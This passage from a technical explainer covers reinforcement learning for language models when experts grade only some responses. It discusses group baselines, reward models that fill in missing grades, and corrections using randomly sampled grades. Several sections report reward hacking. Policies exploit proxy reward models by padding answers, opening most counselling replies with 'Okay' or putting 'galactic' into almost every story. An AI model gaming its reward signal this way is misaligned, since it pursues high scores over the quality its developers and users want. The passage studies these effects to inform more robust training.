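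An agent can still learn how its environment behaves from steps without a visible reward. These steps also add to the counts of actions tried, which guided Parisi and colleagues' agents.

GRPO and the method of Ahmadian and colleagues have no critic, so a response without a grade has no advantage and adds nothing to the policy gradient, even though the developer has already spent compute generating it. Many training recipes also penalize drift from the starting model. This penalty can be computed without a grade, but it doesn't indicate which answers are good.

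A critic that has learned from graded responses to predict the grade of a finished text could make some use of ungraded ones. Its prediction can replace the missing grade, in which case the critic acts as a reward model. Developers often leave the critic out for practical reasons. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, call critic training notoriously unstable and point out that the critic is typically as large as the language model.

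### What happened when the reward came late

Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018), in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*, ran the most direct comparison of missing step rewards with rewards that come only once per episode. They trained simulated robots in MuJoCo with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, and used a critic as the baseline. In one condition the agent got every step reward. In two others, each step reward had a 50% or 90% chance of being replaced with zero, with a new draw in every episode. In the last condition the agent got zero until the final step, when it received the exact total. The scores below are averages over five runs of 5 million steps.

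| Task | All step rewards | 50% hidden | 90% hidden | Exact total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,401 | 3,364 | 2,047 | 252 |
| Humanoid | 4,149 | 3,145 | 1,159 | 532 |
| Humanoid standing up | 100,000 | 98,000 | 114,000 | 44,000 |
| Hopper | 2,252 | 2,132 | 2,264 | 354 |
| Swimmer | 68 | 56 | 37 | 21 |
| Inverted pendulum | 8,694 | 8,968 | 8,826 | 344 |

On three tasks, the agent did as well with 90% of the rewards hidden as with all of them visible. It kept 60% of its score on Walker, 54% on Swimmer and 28% on Humanoid. The drop on Humanoid is larger than expected from the calculation for 1,000 equal steps, probably in part because an untrained humanoid soon falls over, which makes its episodes short. With 20 equal steps, the added standard deviation is 0.67*R*, seven times as large relative to the return as with 1,000.

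When the whole reward came at the end of the episode, the agent did worse on every task, even though it received the exact total for every episode. An agent with 90% of its step rewards hidden still saw about 500,000 of them in 5 million steps, whereas full episodes of 1,000 steps would give only 5,000 totals. A total also doesn't show which of the 1,000 actions earned the reward.

Two other experiments support this. Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, also paid the full return at the last step. They used eight environments, including five MuJoCo tasks that they ran with both PPO and another algorithm, SAC. In almost all environments, the agent had improved little or not at all after a million steps. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, tried milder delays on five MuJoCo tasks, paying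 out the summed rewards every 10, 20 or 40 steps. With a delay of 20 steps, adding a learned reward at every step to the late payments improved PPO on four tasks and made it worse on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. They compared learners with the same delay, so their results don't measure how much the delay itself harms learning.

All of these agents eventually received every reward, which for a language model corresponds to a grading rate of 100%. If experts grade only 10% of a model's responses, its rewards are delayed, because each grade covers a whole response, and also missing for nine responses in ten. None of the three experiments combined delayed and missing rewards.

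Other methods could still learn from one reward per episode. Gangwani and colleagues had a second agent store its ten best episodes so far, ranked by total reward. A network learned to tell the steps in those episodes from the agent's current behaviour, and the agent earned a reward at every step for behaving more like it had in its best episodes. With totals only, this agent scored 2,996 on Walker and 3,602 on Humanoid, compared with 252 and 532 for plain PPO. Holmes and Chi trained a network to predict an episode's total and then extracted a reward for each step from it. Even when that network was trained on only a small set of random behaviour, agents trained on its rewards did better than agents with late rewards in 7 of 13 combinations of task and algorithm, about equally well in 4, and worse in 2.

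Theoretical results for small problems agree. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) recovers step rewards from totals by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. If an episode with two jumps and one turn scores 5, and an episode with one jump and two turns scores 4, then a jump is worth 2 and a turn 1. With noisy scores, the learner needs more episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into *m* equal segments and gives the learner the sum of rewards for each. It proves that the best achievable regret doesn't depend on *m*, so in this setting a single total is nearly as useful as a score for every step. Learning from totals requires the same situations and actions to recur in different combinations, which doesn't happen in long texts.

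Discounting probably explains part of the poor MuJoCo results with late rewards. Holmes and Chi used a discount factor of 0.99 for SAC, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004% of its value. If a task gives a constant reward per step until the robot falls, but delivers the total only at the end, the discounted total is highest when the robot falls after about 100 steps. A delay of 20 steps reduces a reward's value by only 18%. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and doesn't discount it, so language models trained with it don't have this problem, and *DeepSeekMath*'s model did learn from one reward per response. The poor MuJoCo scores for late rewards are therefore a bad guide to language models. The good scores with 90% of step rewards hidden are also a bad guide, because they depended on rewards being spread over the episode.

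### Grading single responses or whole groups

In group-relative training, a response's advantage depends on the grades of other responses to the same prompt, so a missing grade also makes those grades less useful. The control experiments didn't have this problem.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, half of all responses are correct, and experts can grade 800 of the 8,000. One option is to select each response for grading independently with probability *p* = 0.1. Each graded response then has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of being the only one graded for its prompt. If the GRPO formula runs on the graded responses alone, the group mean in that case is the response's own reward and its advantage is zero, so nearly half of the experts' work is wasted.

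A group is useful to the formula only if it has a contrast, meaning at least one correct and one wrong response among those graded. Each response has a 5% chance of being both graded and correct, and the same chance of being both graded and wrong. The share of groups with a contrast is therefore

$$1 - 2(0.95)^8 + (0.9)^8 \approx 0.104$$

The other option is to draw 100 prompts and grade all eight responses to each. The chance that eight responses are all correct or all wrong is under 1%, so almost every graded group has a contrast, and these groups make up 9.9% of all groups. Independent grading produces about as many groups with a contrast, but they have 2.3 grades on average instead of 8.

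Intermediate options include grading two or four randomly chosen responses to each of a larger number of prompts. The table compares the options, each using 800 grades. The last column assumes that only 10% of responses are correct.

| Scheme | Prompts with any grade | Groups with a contrast | Grades in those groups | Groups with a contrast at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent grading | 570 | 104 | 241 | 37 |
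| Two responses per chosen prompt | 400 | 200 | 400 | 72 |
| Four responses per chosen prompt | 200 | 175 | 700 | 69 |
| All eight responses | 100 | 99 | 794 | 57 |

Grading pairs covers four times as many prompts as grading all eight responses and gives twice as many useful groups, but the comparisons are cruder. If one response in eight is correct and experts grade all of them, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of +2.65, because success on this prompt is rare. If experts grade only that response and one wrong one, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a correct and a wrong response to an easy prompt.

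Grades on a scale from 1 to 10 make contrasts more common, but in a pair, dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal grades into +1 and −1, so a 7 against an 8 has the same effect as a 2 against a 9. Physicians could easily disagree by one point about the same answer. The division is optional, and *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou et al., 2025) cites recent findings that it biases the objective without improving performance. Without the division, the 7 and the 8 get advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, and the 2 and the 9 get −3.5 and +3.5.

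At the physicians' rate of 2%, choosing which answers to grade independently of each other works badly with methods that compare answers to the same prompt. If their 100,000 answers are eight answers to each of 12,500 prompts, 87% of the graded answers are the only one graded for their prompt. At a 50% success rate, only about 66 prompts have both a graded success and a graded failure, compared with about 248 if the physicians grade all eight answers to 250 prompts.

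Experiments with reference answers avoid this problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, let the training system acquire a correct answer for up to 20% of prompts. A program can use that one answer to check every response in the group, so grading the whole group takes no extra labelling. By contrast, a physician who grades eight medical answers has to read all eight. Success with 20% of prompts labelled is therefore weaker evidence that training would work with grades for 20% of responses chosen independently, unless the training method can learn from single grades.

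### Baselines that don't need a graded peer

Single grades go to waste only because GRPO takes its baseline from the same group. REINFORCE allows many other baselines. For a given prompt *x*, the baseline's effect on the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument works for any *b* that doesn't depend on the response. The average grade on other prompts and a record of earlier grades both satisfy this condition, and with either one, a single graded response has a usable advantage.

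A poor baseline still makes updates noisier. Zeng and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(r) + (b-\mu)^2$$

where μ is the true average reward for the prompt. Suppose the model succeeds on half of all attempts overall but on 90% of attempts at one easy prompt. With the ideal baseline of 0.9, the average squared advantage on that prompt is 0.09. With the overall average of 0.5 it is 0.25, and with no baseline at all it is 0.90. The shared average is far from ideal here, but it removes most of the avoidable noise and rescues a grade that GRPO would have thrown away.

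With two or more grades per prompt, a developer can combine the two sources. Zeng and colleagues use

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\mu_{\text{peers}} + \lambda\,\hat\mu_{\text{others}}$$

where $\hat\mu_{\text{peers}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt and $\hat\mu_{\text{others}}$ is the average over other prompts. For a large batch, the best weight is close to

$$\lambda = \frac{v}{v+s}, \qquad v = \frac{\sigma^2}{m-1}$$

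Here σ² is the average variance of rewards within a prompt, *s* is the variance of the true averages between prompts, and *m* is the number of rewards per prompt. The shared average should get more weight when a prompt has only a few noisy rewards, and the prompt's own rewards should get more when prompts differ a lot in difficulty.

Suppose σ² is 0.20 and *s* is 0.05, which would fit a 50% success rate with a moderate spread in difficulty. The best weight on the shared average is then 0.8 with two graded responses per prompt and 0.36 with eight. The table shows the average squared advantage for each baseline, leaving out the small error in the shared average. A perfect baseline would give 0.20.

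| Grades per prompt | Peers only | Shared average only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With two grades per prompt, the one other grade is a much worse baseline than the average grade over all the other prompts. Once every grade is usable, independent grading has the advantage of covering 570 prompts instead of 100, and eight grades on one prompt partly repeat the same information. Whole-group grading makes most sense when the training software can only compare responses within a group.

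Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on mathematics, with four responses per prompt, and got better results from the mixture than from peers alone. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) reports lower gradient variance from the same kind of mixture at every group size tested. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a program graded every response, so the gain came from having few responses per prompt. Missing grades also leave few rewards per prompt, and if experts choose responses at random, the same mathematics applies, with *m* counting only graded responses. Neither study shows how large the gain would be with human grades.

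Xu and Ding remove the group altogether. Their method writes one response per prompt and keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt, which serves as the baseline. For rewards of 0 and 1, the estimate is α/(α+β), where α and β are running counts of successes and failures. Before adding a new result *r*, the method shrinks both old counts by a factor ρ:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r)$$

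The factor ρ is smaller if the model has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt, so old results lose weight faster. If both counts are 4 and ρ is 0.9, a success raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.56. The method uses the estimate from before this update to compute the advantage, because a baseline that included the new result would depend on the response.

This method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points on five hard mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. This is good evidence that training doesn't need a graded peer for every response, but weaker evidence that it works when few responses are graded, because a program graded every response and each prompt built up a history. The physicians' 2,000 grades would cover at most 2,000 of the 12,500 prompts, so most prompts would have no history, and the developer would have to use the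 shared average or estimate difficulty from similar prompts.

### One grade for a long agent run

An agent that searches the web or writes software may work for hours before anyone can judge the result. Xu and Ding cite one open model that averages 20 searches per task, and agent sessions with more than 40 tool calls and up to 150,000 tokens of text. If each graded run gets a single grade, leaving other runs ungraded adds the same variance as it would for one-paragraph answers with the same reward and baseline. But the developer spends far more on each ungraded run, and each grade covers many more decisions.

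Grading whole groups is especially difficult here because an expert would have to check eight runs of 150,000 tokens, or 1.2 million tokens, before the model could learn from one prompt. Experts may be able to judge some tasks from the final product, though. Training on a group also has to wait for the slowest run to finish. In Xu and Ding's simulation of runs with very uneven durations, training without groups was 4.35 times as fast. That figure is for computing time and would be different if expert grading were the bottleneck.

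Developers could instead ask experts to grade individual stages of a run. If the reward is divided equally among eight stages and experts see each stage with probability 0.1, the added standard deviation falls from 3*R* to 3*R*/√8, or about 1.06*R*. Experts would still grade a tenth of the material, but they would grade stages from many runs instead of a few complete runs.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that stages are most valuable when experts only approve or reject. In their model, the chance of approval is σ(*z*), where *z* is the total reward of whatever the expert is judging. A run with a total of 6 gets approval 99.8% of the time and a run with a total of 5 gets it 99.3% of the time, so approvals barely distinguish them. If experts judge four stages separately and the missing point belongs to one of them, approval for that stage drops from 82% to 62%. Du and colleagues proved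 that regret under such feedback contains a factor of roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where *H* is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward per step. If $H r_{\max}$ is 12, the factor is about 403 for one verdict on the whole run and 4.5 for verdicts on four stages. Their lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth of this kind. With numerical scores that add up to the true total, more segments help little.

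*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations with 1 to 24 segments and 20 runs per setting. Shorter segments reduced regret when feedback was binary but made only a small difference when it was a sum. Uneven segments generally did worse than equal ones, particularly when one segment was very long. This is a reason not to split an agent run into several short early stages and one very long final stage for the experts to grade.

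All these segment results assume that the value of a run is the sum of the values of its parts. This assumption can fail, because an agent may make a mistake early and correct it later, or complete nine stages perfectly and then delete the file. An expert who grades a single stage may also need to read the earlier ones to understand it, which would reduce the saving in expert time.

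## Predicting the missing grades with a reward model

A reward model can fill in the missing grades in partly graded groups and let the language model learn from ungraded answers too. Predicting these grades is difficult because the language model's answers keep changing during training.

### The loop

Suppose the developer spreads the physicians' 2,000 grades evenly over 100 rounds. Each round then goes as follows:

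1. The language model in training, which this literature calls the policy, writes 1,000 answers.
2. The training system draws 20 of them at random, and physicians grade those.
3. The reward model trains on all the grades collected so far.
4. The reward model predicts grades for the other 980 answers.
5. A policy gradient method updates the policy using all 1,000 rewards.
6. The updated policy writes the next 1,000 answers.

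The reward model has only 20 grades to learn from in the first round, so a developer would probably collect a larger batch before starting, as Christiano and colleagues did for their Atari agents.

Mixing real and predicted grades within a group can make the updates noisier. If the predictions are all one point too low, an answer graded by a physician scores a point higher than equally good ungraded answers in its group. This doesn't favour any type of answer on average, because the graded answers are chosen at random. Using predictions for all 1,000 answers avoids the problem.

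Step 4 is interpolation as long as the new answers resemble graded ones. Suppose the graded answers are between 100 and 300 words long, and their grades rise steadily with length from 4 to 8 because longer answers cover more of what the patient needs. A reward model that has learned this trend predicts a 7 for a 250-word answer, which is about right. If it extends the trend to a 600-word answer, it predicts a 14, even though the scale ends at 10 and a physician might give the answer a 5 because of the padding. The policy gradient favours answers with high predicted grades, so the answers get longer until most of them are outside the range that the physicians graded.

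Collecting more grades at the start doesn't solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on responses from stage *i* of training. Labels from the first stage lead to the parameters $\theta_1$ that minimise $L_1$, but stage *i* needs the parameters $\theta_i$ that minimise $L_i$. By definition,

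$$L_i(\theta_1) \ge L_i(\theta_i)$$

and the gap generally remains even with unlimited labels from the first stage. A network that cannot represent human judgement exactly has to be more accurate in some places than in others, and its training data determine where.

Their remedy is to give old labels new weights. A labelled pair of responses counts for more if the current policy is more likely to write it:

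$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_+ \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_- \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the first policy to write each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times. Ackermann and colleagues report significantly better results than standard training on a summarization task and a chatbot task, without any new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a related approach and reports faster training when the reward model keeps adapting to the policy's current responses. Reweighting has a limit, though, because the error bound Ackermann and colleagues prove grows with the largest weight. If the first policy almost never wrote 600-word answers, its 300-word answers cannot show how physicians would grade longer ones.

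### Why rewards in control tasks are easier to predict

In many control tasks, the agent can't move far from the labelled examples. Four numbers describe the state of a balancing pole, and a walking robot repeats nearly the same stride. A small change in position usually changes the reward only slightly. But in medical text, replacing "5 milligrams" with "5 grams" barely changes the wording and could turn a good answer into a dangerous one.

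Some games display the reward on screen. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict Atari rewards from the image, then blurred parts of the image to see which ones mattered. For Seaquest, the score display mattered most. The network only had to detect that the digits had changed, and its predictions became much noisier when the researchers removed the score. For Breakout, where the displayed score updates one step too late to be useful, the network relied on the position of the ball, and removing the score made no difference. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in their Atari experiments, so this shortcut doesn't explain their results.

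In control tasks, an agent can also learn to do well from a reward model that is wrong. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict reward in a small grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, so the network had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. When they added a second goal, the network's outputs were badly wrong, but an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. They point out that the same network would fail completely if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, because it would reward the agent for touching that object.

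Expert grades are harder to predict partly because experts disagree. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that psychiatrists agreed poorly on language models' responses even with a shared, calibrated rubric. A reward model trained on such grades has to separate differences in response quality from differences between graders.

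### The 2022 measurements of overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a policy's predicted reward keeps rising while its true reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they defined the true reward as the output of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing.

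They then optimised against a proxy in two ways. One was PPO training of a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy doesn't change but writes *n* responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the responses had moved from the original policy's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

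which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely wrote. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β take different values for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

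Setting the derivative to zero gives the best distance at which to stop. For best-of-*n* this is $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning it is $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Because β is in the exponent, a slightly more robust reward model allows much longer training. If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a distance of about 20 to about 55. In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower β.

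More labels also helped, although α and β didn't depend on the number of labels in a simple way. Four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The physicians' 2,000 grades would be right at this threshold, but it may not apply to newer models. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies needed about as many labels as smaller ones to pass it, but they also mention internal findings that contradict this result.

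A KL penalty is the usual precaution against drift. In these experiments it did no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also note that a gold reward model captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels. If physicians approve of an answer that merely looks sound, the answer still counts as good in this set-up.

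### How the gain grows with the number of labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for the number of labels. Apart from a factor for how useful one prompt's labels are for other prompts, the largest possible gain in true reward is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL that the developer allows, and σ is the spread of true rewards between responses. The reasoning is that *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* responses, so the policy can't do better than to pick the best of those. The best of *M* random draws from a bell curve is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$ above the average, which grows very slowly. A small *K* limits the gain in a similar way, because the policy can't concentrate on the best responses without moving away from where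 it started.

In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each reached with best-of-*n* sampling. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. A straight line in *M* explained only 57%.

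On the fitted curve, going from 600 to 20,000 comparisons gives 60% of the improvement from going to 300,000. That favours a small grading budget, but each further improvement requires many more labels. The fit was nearly as good when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

Each prompt in the experiment had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore reflects more prompts as well as more labels, and 2,000 physicians' grades spread over 2,000 different questions could do better or worse than it suggests. The researchers didn't train a policy, and they name policy training and real human preferences as the next things to test.

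The formula depends on the number of labels and how far the policy moves, but not on the grading rate. If the reward model is fitted only once, running ten times as many episodes on the same 2,000 grades leaves *M* unchanged and usually moves the policy further, which can make it worse. In Kazemipour and colleagues' small grid worlds, by contrast, more episodes made up for a low observation rate because every visit could reveal a true reward.

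### A reward model from psychologists' preferences

Baldo and colleagues' clinical counselling experiment is close to the medical example. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient. A reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored every reply. Training took 200 steps of 512 replies each, about 102,000 replies in total. The researchers measured real quality with MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations.

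The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The same thing happened in creative writing with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. The benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

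The researchers' method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 randomly sampled replies with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the scores seem to reward, and writes a penalty for at most one of them. A judge model then applies all current penalties to every reply. With Dynalize, counselling quality peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. MindEval stands in for fresh judgements by psychologists, so these numbers don't measure how the psychologists would have graded the final policy, but they show that overoptimization remains a problem with a current model and a reward model based on expert preferences.

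### Fixed and refreshed reward models

The loop collects new grades on the current policy's responses in every round, whereas Baldo and colleagues' main runs kept one reward model throughout. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared fixed and refreshed reward models using the same number of labels. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated human choices between pairs of responses.

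| Method | Which policy wrote the labelled responses | When the reward model changed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Fitted once, after all labels were in |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | Refitted every 25,600 choices |
| Online | The current policy | Updated every 64 choices |
| Online with selected pairs | The current policy | Updated every 64 choices |

For the same number of labels, every method that collected labels from updated policies did much better than the offline one. The online method with selected pairs needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method with 200,000. It sampled 16 responses to each prompt and collected a label on the pair for which the predictions of an ensemble of 100 small networks differed most, a measure of uncertainty. The tenfold reduction therefore comes from the combination of labelling updated policies' responses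 and selecting the pairs. The plain online method drew its pairs at random, so it is the better guide to random grading, but Asghari and colleagues show its advantage only as a curve and don't give a figure for the reduction in labels. The paper's headline projection of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels extends the fitted curves well beyond the data.

The online method is also an example of a low grading rate. For each batch of 64 choices, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, then did the same for another 64 prompts without requesting any labels. The simulator therefore judged 64 pairs, or 128 of 2,048 responses (about 6%). The updates used the judged pairs and some of the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The experiment didn't vary the grading rate, so it doesn't show what would happen at 1% or 20%. Updating the policy directly from the choices,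 without a reward model, gave clearly worse results, which supports predicting the missing grades instead of discarding ungraded responses.

Frequent updates alone weren't enough, because earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every reward signal, which makes all sampled responses slightly more likely. Their simulator also returns judgements immediately, whereas training with physicians would have to wait for each batch of 64 judgements.

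Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, separated the effect of fresh labels from the effect of a larger training set for the reward model. In each of four rounds, they had a gold reward model label 1,000 new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy again from its original starting point. The models were tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million in most of the reward models.

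In the first round, the true reward eventually collapsed below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even far from the starting policy, including when the fourth reward model used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first had. The improvement must therefore have come from which responses the labels covered. Using all 4,000 comparisons worked better still. The experiment doesn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, so we can't tell how much of the total gain a developer would get by buying more labels at the start.

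Gao and colleagues had predicted the benefit of such rounds without testing it. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers its total distance *d* in *k* equal stages with a new reward model for each, their formula gives an extra gain of

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing returns, with little improvement after the third round. However, they restarted the policy each round, which is not one of the formula's assumptions. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a new reward model.

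### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it ranks pairs of responses correctly. An average like this can hide the errors that matter for training. Suppose a reward model predicts the grades of 990 answers perfectly but gives 10 points to each of ten others that deserve 4. Its average error over the 1,000 answers is only 0.06 points. If none of the other answers earns more than 9, the ten bad answers have the highest predicted rewards, so training makes answers like them more common.

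The test responses may also differ from the ones the policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They added a sixth that ranked all responses perfectly but gave them very similar rewards. The table shows three of the five, the sixth, and the separate reward model they used as the true reward.

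| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance of its rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, similar rewards | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the third reward model over the first, even though the third is worse on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that training policies with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

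The perfect ranker also did badly, but for a different reason. Its nearly equal rewards produce advantages close to zero, so the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance eight times smaller at least doubles this lower bound. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These correlations aren't general estimates, because they come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to make the point. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would offset a uniformly small spread, but the main experiments used a method that doesn't. Over longer training, accuracy matters more, because an inaccurate reward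 model causes the true reward to level off sooner or fall.

Benchmarks for reward models have the same weakness. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), six reward models, all matched to the policy they trained, scored from 59.9 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models based on a different policy or different prompts did well on the benchmark and in best-of-*n* sampling but worse in PPO training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the rankings of the policies those models produced under PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

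### Whether fresh random grades catch the drift

Random grading addresses this problem directly. In every round, the physicians grade a random sample of the policy's current answers, so the developer can compare predicted and real grades on those answers. The developer has to make this comparison before training the reward model on the new grades, or the errors will look smaller than they are.

Detecting a smaller drift in the average prediction error takes more grades, and at a lower grading rate the policy trains for longer before the developer has them. Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. With the 20 grades from one round, the average error is uncertain by about 0.45 points, so a drift of half a point could easily be chance. With 100 grades from five rounds, the uncertainty falls to 0.2 points, and the same drift is unlikely to be chance. The policy has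 written 5,000 answers by then, 5% of the whole run. At a tenth of the grading rate, it would have written 50,000, or half of the run.

Baldo and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support. Their separate language model identified 20 habits worth penalising after reading only about 1,300 of 102,000 counselling replies, a little over 1%. But it saw many replies side by side, with their scores. A psychologist who grades a single reply has no reason to mark it down for beginning with "Okay". The habit is a problem only because most replies share it, so the grades could stay high while the policy becomes more and more repetitive.

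Finding the drift also doesn't repair it. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the habits they had discovered, and the policy still overoptimised. Retraining on fresh random grades, which they didn't do, would also cover problems nobody had listed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that updating the reward model along with the policy reduces the mismatch between them, but warns that the two can settle into a new form of the same problem that is harder to see. Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies were hard to rescue, so a developer who detects a drift should probably return to a copy of the policy saved before the drift began and retrain the reward model from there.

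## Correcting predictions with sampled grades and choosing the grading rate

Grades on a fresh random sample of answers can be used both to retrain the reward model for later rounds and to correct its current predictions. The correction works because the model's average error on the sample is an estimate of its average error on the ungraded answers.

### A corrected grade for every response

Suppose the policy writes ten similar answers. The reward model predicts a 7 for each, physicians would give each a 4, and a physician grades one of them, chosen at random. If the developer uses the real grade for that answer and the predictions for the other nine, the ten average 6.7, so most of the error remains. The corrected grade gives the one real observation more weight:

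$$\tilde r = f + \frac{m}{p}\,(r-f)$$

Here *f* is the predicted grade, *r* is the expert's grade, *p* is the grading rate, and *m* is 1 for a graded response and 0 for an ungraded one. The nine ungraded responses keep their predicted grade of 7. The graded one gets 7 + 10 × (4 − 7) = −23, so the ten corrected grades average 4.

With random selection, *m*/*p* averages 1 for every response, so the corrected grade averages *f* + (*r* − *f*) = *r*. The estimator is therefore unbiased with any reward model, although bad predictions add noise. If the reward model predicts a 14 for a padded answer that deserves a 5, the corrected grade still averages 5, and the policy gains nothing on average from the padding.

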